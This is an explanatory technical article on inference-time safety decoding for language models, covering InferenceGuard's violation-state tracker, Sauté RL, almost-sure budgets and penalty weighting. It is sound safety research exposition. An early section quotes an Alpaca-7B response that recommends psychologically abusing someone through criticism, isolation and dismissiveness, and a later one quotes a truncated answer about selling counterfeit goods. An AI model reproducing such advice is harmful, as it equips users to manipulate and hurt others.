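# Tracking safety violations during language model decoding

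## Language model decoding and safety constraints

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to produce text. Changing the decoding procedure can therefore change the output without changing the model. One family of methods uses this to limit harmful output. As the response is generated, the decoder keeps a running total of the harm measured by a scoring model and steers away from continuations that would push the total past a fixed limit. The main example is InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues introduced in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025). The first version appeared in February 2025 and a revision in June of that year. *Transactions on Machine Learning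 Research* published a journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, in 2026.

The appendix of the February 2025 version includes a response that becomes harmful halfway through. A user asks how to make someone feel so bad about themselves that they doubt their own abilities. Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model without safety training, answers in two sentences, using a decoder that already penalizes harmful text. The first sentence warns that making people feel bad about themselves is harmful and dangerous. The second recommends criticising the person relentlessly, cutting them off from the people close to them, and dismissing how they feel.

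Anyone who stopped reading at the first full stop would find nothing wrong, and anyone who waited for the end would have the whole recipe. What would a decoder have to store in order to step in between? A score for unfinished text, to begin with. Then a running total, because the advice worsens by degrees: a line about criticism might pass on its own, while criticism plus isolation plus coldness adds up to a manual for abuse. Then a limit to hold the total against. It also needs alternatives, other continuations from the same point, or all it can do is break off mid-sentence. Alternatives did exist in this case. Steering the same model, InferenceGuard produced an answer that calls the manipulation harmful and urges the user not to try it. (Ji and colleagues chose the example, so it is no guide to how often this happens.)

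### From probabilities to text

Take a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. Together they form the prefix. The base model, meaning the language model whose weights stay fixed throughout, computes one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The result is the next-token distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Sampling means drawing one token from this distribution at random, appending it to the prefix, and running the model again on the longer prefix. The loop ends at a special end-of-sequence token or at a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

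$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Many deployed systems remove unlikely tokens before sampling, but in their February 2025 experiments Ji and colleagues sampled from the model's unmodified distribution. Every possible string therefore had some chance of appearing, which matters when a guarantee has to cover every response.

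### Three ways to search

Plain sampling commits to each token as it comes. Search procedures draw several candidates, score them and throw most of them away.

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The decoder samples N complete responses independently, scores each one, and returns the best. It needs only samples from the base model, and the scorer only has to judge finished text. But because scoring happens after generation, the decoder cannot use the scores to steer a response away from a violation. If all N responses become unsafe in their second sentence, best-of-N still completes them and returns the least unsafe one.

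Blockwise search applies best-of-N selection to successive blocks of tokens. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues sample N continuations of a fixed number of tokens from the current prefix, append the one with the highest score, and repeat until the chosen block contains the end-of-sequence token. For a 128-token response with four candidates per choice, best-of-4 and blockwise search with 32-token blocks both generate 512 tokens, but best-of-4 chooses once and blockwise search chooses four times. Each time blockwise search rejects a block, it rules out every response that would have continued from that block. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes this as effectively scoring an exponentially large number of full responses. If a block is as long as the whole response, blockwise search is the same as best-of-N.

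In practice, the extra choices reduce the number of candidates needed. Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. The decoder can also release each block as soon as it has chosen it, so the reader does not have to wait for N complete essays. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap on 1,024 prompts from a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. Blockwise search with 16-token blocks and four candidates beat best-of-16 on the worst of several rewards.

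Beam search keeps several prefixes, or beams, at once. Traditionally, the decoder extends each beam by one token, ranks the results by probability, and keeps the top few. Alignment methods use a reward in the ranking, and can extend each beam by a block of tokens instead of a single token. In its main runs in the February 2025 version, InferenceGuard samples 128 blocks of 32 tokens per round and keeps the best 32 blocks. Keeping only one block per round would make this ordinary blockwise search. Keeping more reduces the risk of committing to a block that scores well now but leads to poor continuations.

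Both blockwise and beam search need a score for a response that has not ended yet. Mudgal and colleagues define the ideal one as the average reward of the finished response if the base model simply carried on from the current prefix:

$$V^\star(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y) \;\big|\; \text{the base model completes } y_{\le t} \,\big].$$

Realistic text has too many possible endings for anyone to compute this average exactly, so a small network, the critic, learns to predict it from sample responses.

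### Decoding as a constrained decision process

A decoder that must be both useful and safe needs two kinds of score. The task reward measures how well a response does what the prompt asked. Ji and colleagues use its negative, the task cost, so that lower is better for both scores, and they assign it once, at the end-of-sequence token. The safety cost measures harm, with higher values for more harmful text. The decoder needs this score earlier, so that it can detect harm before the response is complete, and the February 2025 version therefore assumes a safety cost for partial responses. A cost model, which is a network trained on human judgements of harm, computes the safety cost. The safety budget $d$ is the largest total safety cost allowed for one response, and it is 10 in that version's experiments.

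The standard framework for combining such pieces is the constrained Markov decision process, which models step-by-step choices that should minimize one quantity while keeping another within a limit. In decoding, the state $s_t$ is the prefix, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition appends that token to the prefix: $s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus y_t$. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, so the base model and a steered decoder are both policies.

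Text generation is unusual among the problems that safe reinforcement learning studies because appending a token to a string has exactly one result. A robot that turns its wheels, by contrast, may skid and end up somewhere else. In decoding, all the randomness is in the choice of token, and the decoder can undo a bad choice, losing only the computation spent on it.

The problem then reads

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{task}}(s_t, y_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{safety}}(s_t, y_t)\Big] \le d.$$

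The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over the responses that policy $\pi$ produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. The February 2025 version sets it to 0.999, so the effect is mild, and a cost on the 128th token has about 88 per cent of the weight of the same cost on the first.

InferenceGuard takes its approach to the constraint from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which developed it for reinforcement learning in general. *Sauté RL* requires safety costs to be zero or positive, so the total can never fall. Once a prefix exceeds the budget, every response that continues it does too, and a decoder can discard the prefix without working out how it would have ended. If costs could be negative, a response might exceed the budget and later return within it, so early rejection would not be justified.

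### A limit on the average and a limit on every response

The constraint above limits only the average safety cost, so individual responses can still exceed the budget. For example, if the budget is 10 and nine of ten responses to the same prompt have a cost of 0 while one has a cost of 50, the average is 5. The policy satisfies the constraint even though one user in ten receives a response with a cost five times the budget.

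An almost-sure constraint removes the average:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_{\text{safety}}(s_t, y_t) \le d\Big] = 1.$$

Because responses have a maximum length and the vocabulary is finite, the almost-sure constraint requires every response with a positive probability to stay within the budget. The policy with one bad response in ten therefore fails. The February 2025 version describes "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is looser than the definition. Sootla and colleagues give two reasons for using the stricter form. A 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough for an aircraft, and a car that keeps to its lane on average can still kill someone.

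Researchers settled for constraining the average safety cost largely because it is convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), which covers seven ways to write a safety constraint, points out that an expected safety cost has the same mathematical form as an expected reward. Existing algorithms can therefore work on a sum of the two, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The probability that a total cost stays under a limit is harder to break into a sum over steps.

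*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how a limit that must hold with probability one differs from a limit on the average. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which stops both. If damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so damage is 5 in every episode. If only average damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It earns the same average reward, but its damage varies widely and works out to more than 5 in about a third of episodes and more than 15 in about one in twenty. This policy needs no record of the past, whereas the strict policy has to count its moves left. A decoder under an almost-sure constraint also needs such a record, which is why InferenceGuard adds a variable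 to the state to track the remaining budget. Ji and colleagues call this variable a safety state or "constraint tracker". It can equally be called a violation state, since its value shows whether the response has used up its budget.

With language models, too, a low average cost can hide unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) starts from a model whose average safety cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Costs could be negative, so very safe responses cancelled out harmful ones. The paper's term for this is "safety compensation". Further training against the average did not make the model safer, as one would expect, since it already met the constraint. Training that penalised each unsafe response separately did reduce their number.

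A theorem that holds "with high probability" does not necessarily limit the cost of each individual run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its safety condition holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, but that probability is over the randomness in training, and the condition limits only the average cost. The paper states explicitly that individual runs may exceed this limit.

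*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which trains a model's weights to be safe, argues against enforcing its safety limit on each sample. The paper argues that this would mean a worst-case constraint over the whole space of responses and a brittle optimisation driven by the largest violation, so it enforces the limit in expectation. This is a serious objection for training, because one set of weights has to serve every prompt. A decoder has only one prompt and a limited number of candidate blocks, so it can check each block against the budget before keeping it, although there may be none that fits.

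Softmax gives every string some probability, so the unsteered base model violates the stricter, almost-sure constraint if even one over-budget string exists. Making harmful responses a thousand times rarer greatly improves the average but still violates the constraint, so the decoder has to exclude them entirely.

### Why act during decoding

The usual alternative is to retrain the model, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights to make the answers people prefer more likely. A retrained model takes little computation to run, but Mudgal and colleagues note that its objective is hard to change afterwards, and Ji and colleagues add that the training is resource-intensive and prone to overfitting. With a frozen base model, an operator can tighten the budget or swap the cost model without another training run, but every response takes more computation.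 In the February 2025 version, Alpaca-7B took 1.1 seconds per response on its own and 65 seconds under InferenceGuard, or 71 with the critic. Search accounts for much of the increase, since a beam search with the same 128 candidates and an ordinary safety penalty took 32 seconds. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been safety-trained, the time rose from 1.2 seconds to 39.

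## How the violation state is updated and penalised

The violation state, written $z$, starts at the safety budget $d$ and falls as the response runs up safety cost. After each step the decoder subtracts the new safety cost $c_t$ and divides by the discount factor $\gamma$:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Sootla and colleagues derived this rule for reinforcement learning, and Ji and colleagues applied it to text in the February 2025 version of InferenceGuard. Each step in their formula is one token. The same arithmetic works for blocks if $c_t$ is the cost of a whole block and $\gamma$ is the discount per block, and using blocks keeps examples shorter.

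### Why the update divides by the discount

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the rule is plain subtraction. With discounting, a cost at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so the budget that remains after step $t$ is

$$w_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma^k c_k.$$

A decoder could track $w_t$ directly, but it would then need to know the step number in order to give each new cost the right weight. Sootla and colleagues track the scaled quantity $z_t = w_{t-1}/\gamma^t$ instead, and the step number drops out:

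$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_t}{\gamma^{t+1}} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma^t c_t}{\gamma^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The next value of $z$ now depends only on its current value and the new cost. This Markov property lets standard methods for decision processes treat $z$ as part of the state. Dividing by a positive number preserves the sign, so $z$ is negative exactly when the response has overspent its budget. The scaled value is the largest cost the next step can have without overspending.

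Take a budget of 10 and four blocks with costs 3, 4, 0 and 5.

| Block | Safety cost | $z$ after the block, $\gamma = 1$ | $z$ after the block, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | −0.4 |

Without discounting, the costs add up to 12, which is 2 over the budget. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they add up to $3 + 3.6 + 0 + 3.645 = 10.245$, which is 0.245 over. In the third row of costs, $z$ (last column) rises from 4.2 to 4.7 even though nothing is added to the budget. After subtracting the discounted costs, 3.4 of the budget remains both before and after that block. But a cost in the fourth block is multiplied by 0.729, so 3.4 is enough to cover a cost of 4.7 there.

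In the undiscounted column, the second block has a cost of 4 and reduces the state from 7 to 3, so the decoder allows it. If the decoder considered the same block in fourth place and the cost model again gave it a 4, the state would fall from 3 to −1 and the decoder would penalise the block. A fixed threshold on the cost of each block would treat the two cases alike.

Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to control theory. In 2005, Daryin and Kurzhanski studied machines with a limit on total control effort, and added a state that falls as the controller uses effort. They assumed that the controller knows exactly how the machine responds, an assumption that reinforcement learning does not make. In 2017, Chow and colleagues used the same subtraction and division to limit the average of the worst outcomes. Their method optimises the starting value, whereas Sauté RL sets it to the budget the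 operator has chosen.

### Discounting and late violations

Discounting gives less weight to harm that comes later in a response. If the four blocks come in the order 0, 3, 4, 5 and $\gamma$ stays at 0.9, the discounted total is about 9.6, the state ends at 0.6, and the response passes. Without discounting, the total is 12 in any order, and the response fails.

This property is awkward for text because the harmful part often follows a harmless opening, as in the Alpaca-7B example. The discount of 0.999 per token in the February 2025 version has little effect on short responses. But if only the last of 2,000 tokens were harmful, its cost could reach about 74 before the response exceeded a budget of 10.

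Sootla and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the safety discount to 1 in all their Sauté experiments. Their formulation discounts task cost and safety cost separately, so this did not change the task objective. Ji and colleagues use a single $\gamma$ for both. Discounting is useful in theory because it keeps sums finite over endless episodes, but a response with a maximum length has a finite total without it, so $\gamma = 1$ seems the better choice for the safety cost.

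### From one limit to a limit at every step

If no cost is negative, the running total never falls, so checking it at every step is equivalent to checking the final total. Sootla and colleagues concede that turning one constraint into infinitely many seems counterintuitive, but it gives each step its own pass or fail result, which they can build into that step's cost.

The equivalence fails if costs can be negative. With a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4, 5 and −4, the total is 8, which is within the budget. But the state takes the values 7, 3, −2 and 2, so a decoder that checks every step would reject the response after the third block. Ji and colleagues assume non-negative costs, reasoning that a safety violation normally incurs a penalty, but real cost models also produce negative scores.

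With a check available at every step, the constraint can move into the task cost:

$$\tilde{C}_{\text{task}}(s_t, z_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} C_{\text{task}}(s_t, y_t) & \text{if } z_t > 0, \\ +\infty & \text{if } z_t \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The reshaped cost equals the ordinary task cost while some budget remains and is infinite once the budget is used up. The decoder minimises the average of this reshaped cost, with no separate constraint. Averaging was a problem earlier because low-cost responses could offset high-cost ones, but no finite cost can offset an infinite one. A policy with any chance of using up the budget therefore has an infinite average cost, so any policy with a finite average keeps every response within the limit. In practice, a large finite number $n$, called the violation penalty, replaces infinity, and the guarantee then needs a further argument.

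Sauté RL penalises only $z < 0$, while the February 2025 version of InferenceGuard penalises $z \le 0$. With a budget of 10, a response with costs 3, 4 and 3 ends at exactly zero, so InferenceGuard would penalise it even though it satisfies the constraint as written. Exact ties are unlikely when a neural network supplies the costs. The difference matters more when an operator wants a budget of zero, because every response would start out penalised under InferenceGuard's rule.

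The formula penalises step $t$ according to $z_t$, the value before that step's safety cost is subtracted. In the worked example, the fourth block starts with 3 left, so the formula leaves that block's task cost unchanged and applies the penalty at the fifth block. If the response ends after four blocks, the formula never applies the penalty. InferenceGuard's search avoids this problem by scoring each candidate block with the value of $z$ after the block.

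### What the state adds when the prefix is already known

In a control task, $z$ gives the policy information it would otherwise lack. A pendulum's physical state is its angle and speed, and it can reach the same state by a safe route or an unsafe one. A policy given only the current state cannot distinguish between the two routes.

Text differs from a pendulum because the prefix contains every token written so far. A fixed cost model always gives the same tokens the same costs, so anyone with the prefix, the cost model and the budget can compute $z$. The violation state is therefore convenient for text, but it adds no new information about the response.

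Tracking the remaining budget $z$ explicitly is still convenient. InferenceGuard's critic takes the base model's internal activations as input, and these encode the whole prefix. To estimate the remaining budget from those activations alone, the critic would have to learn to imitate the cost model. Ji and colleagues avoid this by also giving it $z$ directly, as a single unaltered number. Updating $z$ takes one subtraction and one division per step. Each beam in a beam search has its own copy of $z$, so the decoder can accept a block after one prefix and penalise an equally costly block after another without adding up the costs of either prefix again.

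A critic also cannot infer the budget from the prefix alone. The same half-finished answer with a running cost of 7 has 3 left under a budget of 10 and 13 left under a budget of 20. A critic that also reads $z$ can in principle distinguish these cases.

The reshaped cost is the same whether 9 or 0.1 of the budget is left, so $z$ provides no gradual pressure towards safety. Suppose 3 is left, and the decoder has to choose between a block with a safety cost of 0 and a block with a safety cost of 2.9 that scores slightly better on the task. Going by the reshaped cost alone, it picks the second block, and then almost any further safety cost uses up the budget.

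Ji and colleagues considered adding the violation state to two existing methods, ARGS and RE-Control, but found the combination ineffective and left it out of their comparison. ARGS chooses each token by combining the base model's probabilities with a reward, and RE-Control uses a small trained network to adjust the base model's activations during decoding. Both methods commit to one token at a time, so $z$ has no influence on their choices until it changes sign, and by then they cannot revise the tokens already chosen. To be useful, the violation state needs a decoder that keeps alternative continuations available, or a critic that can predict a violation while some budget remains.

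### What Sauté RL found in control tasks

Sauté is short for "safety augmented". Sootla and colleagues implemented the extra state and the reshaped cost as a wrapper around a simulator, so they barely had to change the learning algorithms. They used the wrapper with five algorithms and, with one exception, tested each on 100 episodes for each of five random seeds.

In the simplest task, an agent swings a pendulum upright while avoiding a forbidden angle, with a budget of 30. The wrapped model-free agents, which learn without a model of the pendulum's physics, stayed within the budget in every test episode. Agents that constrained the average cost exceeded the budget in some episodes.

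Sootla and colleagues measured the difference during training on a robot-arm task with a budget of 10. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for limiting the average safety cost, had a mean cost of 9.95, but its 90th percentile was 11.69 and its 99th was 13.18. The Sauté agent had a mean of 4.51 and a 99th percentile of 9.12, and its task score was within one per cent of the other method's.

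In the double pendulum task, the agents that constrained the average safety cost met the limit in an undesirable way. They kept the cost low from some starting positions and let it run high from others. The physics in this task is deterministic, so random disturbances did not cause the difference.

The constraint held less reliably in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal beside an unsafe area. A few of the Sauté agent's test episodes exceeded the budget. The comparison with other methods is also less informative here, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at about the average safety cost of an unconstrained agent. Methods that limit the average therefore had almost nothing to correct, which would explain why they behaved much like the unconstrained agent.

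Sootla and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the penalty, the double-pendulum agent behaved like an unconstrained one. With the penalty but without the extra state, it stayed safe but did much worse at the task, because it could not observe its remaining budget and acted so cautiously that it left part of it unused. In the single-pendulum task, removing the state hurt performance little, since all test episodes began near the same position and used up the budget in much the same way. These results support tracking the budget when the policy cannot otherwise observe it. They are weaker evidence for doing so in text generation, where the prefix already determines the accumulated cost.

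The size of the penalty, $n$, had little effect on safety when Sootla and colleagues tested values from 0 to 100,000 on the double pendulum. With a budget of 40, the 95th percentile of the safety cost stayed between 39.4 and 39.7. Even $n = 0$ worked fairly well, probably because the recorded task costs were negative, so a step assigned a cost of 0 was still worse than a normal one. The best average task result came at $n = 1,000$. Values of 10,000 and above produced more outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training. Such problems are less likely to affect a decoder, because it uses $n$ to rank candidates and does not train the base model on it. InferenceGuard's critic does need training, but it predicts the task cost and the chance of staying within budget separately, so Ji and colleagues can change $n$ without retraining it.

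The budget enters only as the starting value of $z$, so a trained policy can also run with a budget it was not trained for. Sootla and colleagues tested agents trained with a budget of 60 on budgets of 40 and 80. They performed about as well as agents trained for those budgets, except that some episodes went over the limit. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better. This makes sense, since an agent trained with a budget of 60 often reaches states with 40 left but never any with 80 left.

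Changing the budget requires no training for a decoder that checks $z$ directly, but a critic may be less flexible. The February 2025 version lists a single training budget of 10, and the Sauté results suggest that a critic intended for several budgets should be trained on several.

### Choosing the budget

In the pendulum tasks, the budget has a physical meaning. The safety cost of a step is 1 when the pole is exactly at the forbidden angle, and it falls to 0 at 50 degrees to either side. An episode with the double pendulum lasts at most 200 steps, so a budget of 40 allows the pole to stay at the forbidden angle for a fifth of the longest episode. An engineer can decide whether that is acceptable.

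A budget of 10 on a language model's response is a total on the scale of one particular cost model, so an operator who switches to another cost model needs a new budget. The operator can gauge how strict a budget is by checking how many unsteered responses already meet it. In the February 2025 version, about 29 per cent of Alpaca-7B's unsteered responses met the budget of 10, as did about 76 per cent of those from the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3.

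Setting the budget to the unconstrained average, as Safety Gym does, would work badly here because the most harmful base models would get the largest budgets. It would be more defensible to collect responses that human reviewers have accepted or rejected, score them with the cost model, and set the budget where it best separates the two groups.

Even a well-chosen total budget can allow a seriously harmful block. Under a budget of 10, a single block can use 9.9 if the rest of the response uses almost nothing, so a response could stay within budget while containing working instructions for a weapon. A separate limit on each block would cover this case. A single budget also pools different kinds of harm, so insults use up the same allowance as privacy violations. Separate budgets would need a separate $z$ for each kind. Sootla and colleagues did not treat several constraints at once, and they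 expect reshaping the cost to be harder in that case.

A fixed budget is also tighter for long responses than for short ones. Suppose a cost model wrongly gives harmless text a cost of 0.02 per token. Without discounting, a 100-token answer uses 2 of its budget of 10, and a 500-token answer uses all of it. The easiest way to stay within the budget is then to stop early. Ji and colleagues saw something similar in ARGS with added safety terms, whose answers were often safe but scored poorly on the task because most were very short. One breaks off after "There are several strategies to sell counterfeit goods legally that won't". That version of ARGS used a weighted safety penalty instead of a violation state, but a fixed budget creates the same incentive, and only the task reward counters it.

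Letting the budget grow in proportion to length would remove this pressure, but it would let harmless padding offset harmful text. At 10 per 128 tokens, a 1,280-token answer would have a budget of 100, so a long, polite essay could include a harmful passage that uses 90. The decoder also cannot determine the final length in advance, so it would have to add to the budget as it goes, say by 3 for every block. A response at −2 could then rise to 1 by adding one harmless block, so the decoder could no longer discard a prefix as soon as its state turned negative.

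Discounting already acts as a mild form of growing budget. With $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, a response with a safety cost of exactly 0.01 per token keeps its state at 10 forever, since $(10 - 0.01)/0.999 = 10$. Any response below that rate can also continue indefinitely. Unlike a fixed top-up, discounting cannot bring a negative state back above zero, because dividing a negative number by 0.999 makes it slightly more negative. Early rejection therefore remains valid, but discounting is also more lenient towards harm that occurs late in a response.

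There is little reason to let the budget grow for harm such as dangerous instructions, because a reader can use the instructions however much harmless text surrounds them. The main reason for a growing budget is that the cost model wrongly assigns small scores to harmless text. It would be better to correct those errors in the cost model, for instance by treating every score below some threshold as zero.

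## Fixed penalties, reward shaping and Lagrange multipliers

The usual alternative to a safety budget is a price on safety cost. The decoder gives each candidate a single score,

$$\text{score}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $c$ is the safety cost and $\lambda$ is a fixed positive weight, and it keeps the candidate with the highest score. The weight works as an exchange rate. With $\lambda = 2$, one more unit of safety cost is acceptable if it brings more than two extra units of reward. The rule has no upper limit, so a response with enough reward wins however harmful it is.

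Best-of-N, blockwise search and beam search can all rank candidates this way without tracking extra state. Ji and colleagues built several of InferenceGuard's baselines on such scores.

### Weighted scores at every token

ARGS applies a weighted score to each token. At every step, as Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, describe it, the decoder takes the $k$ tokens that the base model considers most likely, appends each one to the prefix, and runs a reward model on the result. It then scores each token $v$ as

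$$s(v) = \text{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<t} \oplus v),$$

where the first term is the base model's own score for the token and $w$ is a fixed weight. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and a random version samples among the $k$ tokens in favour of higher scores. With $w = 0$ the greedy version is ordinary greedy decoding. The main experiments used $k = 10$, $w = 1.5$ and responses of up to 128 tokens, so a full-length response required 1,280 reward-model scores.

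On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over greedy decoding. This is weak evidence of better responses, because the same reward model steered the decoding and measured the result. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding in 64.33 per cent of comparisons. As $w$ increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward over coherence. If they are right, setting a very large safety weight is an unreliable way to make token-by-token decoding safe.

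The original ARGS uses one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. An operator with a separate cost model can replace $r$ with $r - \lambda c$, but with a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty for a token doesn't depend on how much safety cost the response has already accumulated. If token costs add up and the prefix has a total of $S$, the score of every candidate token includes the same term $-\lambda S$, which cancels in the comparison. With $\lambda = 2$, a token with a cost of 1 has its score reduced by 2 whether the response has used 0 or 9.5 of a budget of 10. Beam search is less affected because it compares prefixes with different totals, so a high total lowers a beam's score relative to the others, but there is still no total at which it rejects a beam outright.

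### Reward shaping leaves the best response unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers also add terms to the reward at each step for a different purpose, called reward shaping. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives a learner little guidance, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts how a badly designed shaping reward led an agent that was supposed to cycle to a goal to ride in circles instead.

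Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids such accidents. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing, since the potential at the end of the loop is the same as at the start. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

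$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If finished episodes have a potential of zero, the total shaping bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. In text generation the starting state is the prompt, so every response to that prompt gets the same total bonus, and shaping doesn't change which response is best.

For example, take $\gamma = 1$ and a potential that is higher when the text so far looks safer. The prompt has a potential of 5. A safe response reaches 6 after its first sentence and 8 after its second, then drops to 0 when it ends, so its bonuses are $+1$, $+2$ and $-8$. A response whose second sentence is harmful reaches 6, then 1, then 0, so its bonuses are $+1$, $-5$ and $-1$. Both sets of bonuses add up to $-5$. The harmful response loses 5 points at its second sentence, but it loses only 1 point when it ends, while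 the safe response loses 8.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner whose initial value estimates include these potentials makes the same updates as a learner that receives the shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping therefore only changes where learning starts, which can speed up learning but cannot impose a constraint, because a constraint has to change which response is best whenever the highest-reward response is unsafe.

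The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which a decoder with limited search may not find. A decoder that looks only one sentence ahead would avoid the harmful sentence in the example, because it leads to a lower potential. But if the decoder compared the two finished responses, their bonuses would be equal and it would choose on task reward alone.

Sootla and colleagues' reshaped cost also changes the cost at each step, but its violation penalty does not cancel by the end, so it changes the optimum. The two techniques can be combined. A potential that rises with $z$ would add the gradual pressure towards safety that the violation state lacks. With 3 left in the budget and a potential of $0.5z$, a block with a cost of 0 would have an advantage of 1.45 over a block with a cost of 2.9. The best response within the budget would stay the same as long as the potential returned to zero at the end.

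### When no weight selects the best safe response

Suppose the decoder has three finished responses to choose from, and the safety budget is 1.5.

| Response | Task reward | Safety cost | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.5 | 0 | Yes |
| A | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 14 | 2 | No |

A is the most useful response within the budget, but no fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ selects it. The weighted scores are $8 - \lambda$ for A, 3.5 for B and $14 - 2\lambda$ for C, so A outscores B only when $\lambda$ is below 4.5 and outscores C only when $\lambda$ is above 6. Weights below 5.25 select C, and weights above 5.25 select B. At exactly 5.25, B and C tie at 3.5 while A scores 2.75. A budget rule selects A because C exceeds the budget and A has a higher reward than B.

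On a graph of reward against cost, the straight line from B to C passes through a reward of 8.75 at a cost of 1. A has the same cost but a reward of 8, so it lies below the line. A weighted score can never rank a point first if it lies below this line. If A had a reward of 9, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 5 and 5.5 would select it.

Even then, a weight that works for one prompt may fail for another. Suppose a second prompt has the same safety costs but twice the rewards, so that B earns 7, A earns 18 and C earns 28. The weight must now be between 10 and 11 to select A, so no single weight selects A for both prompts, whereas the budget rule does.

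A weighted score works better if the limit applies to the average safety cost. In the original three-response example, a decoder that gives B 25 per cent of the time and C 75 per cent of the time has an average safety cost of exactly 1.5 and an average reward of 11.375, well above A's 8. This mixture is the best policy under an expected constraint. B and C tie at a weight of 5.25, which shows that they are the two responses to mix. The mixture is unacceptable under an almost-sure constraint because it breaks the limit 75 per cent of the time.

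### Calibrating the weight

Operators often choose $\lambda$ by trial and error. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from an explicit limit $\tau$ on the average safety cost. Their starting point is the constrained problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

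The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the steered policy moves from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,\text{score}(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The exponent contains the weighted score $r - \lambda c$, and $Z_\lambda(x)$ scales the probabilities so they sum to one. The formula replaces a search over all policies with a search over one number, $\lambda$. The average cost under $\pi_\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the $\lambda$ at which the average meets the limit.

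To estimate that weight, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 responses from the base model for each of 2,000 prompts and scored each response once. For each trial value of $\lambda$, they reweighted these samples with the exponential factor above instead of generating new text. They then repeated the calibration on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights as a cautious estimate. The weighted score $r - \lambda c$ can then replace the reward in an existing decoder.

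Their results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B show how the weight changes with the limit. This cost model's scores can be negative, and lower scores mean safer text.

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated $\lambda$ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None exists | – |

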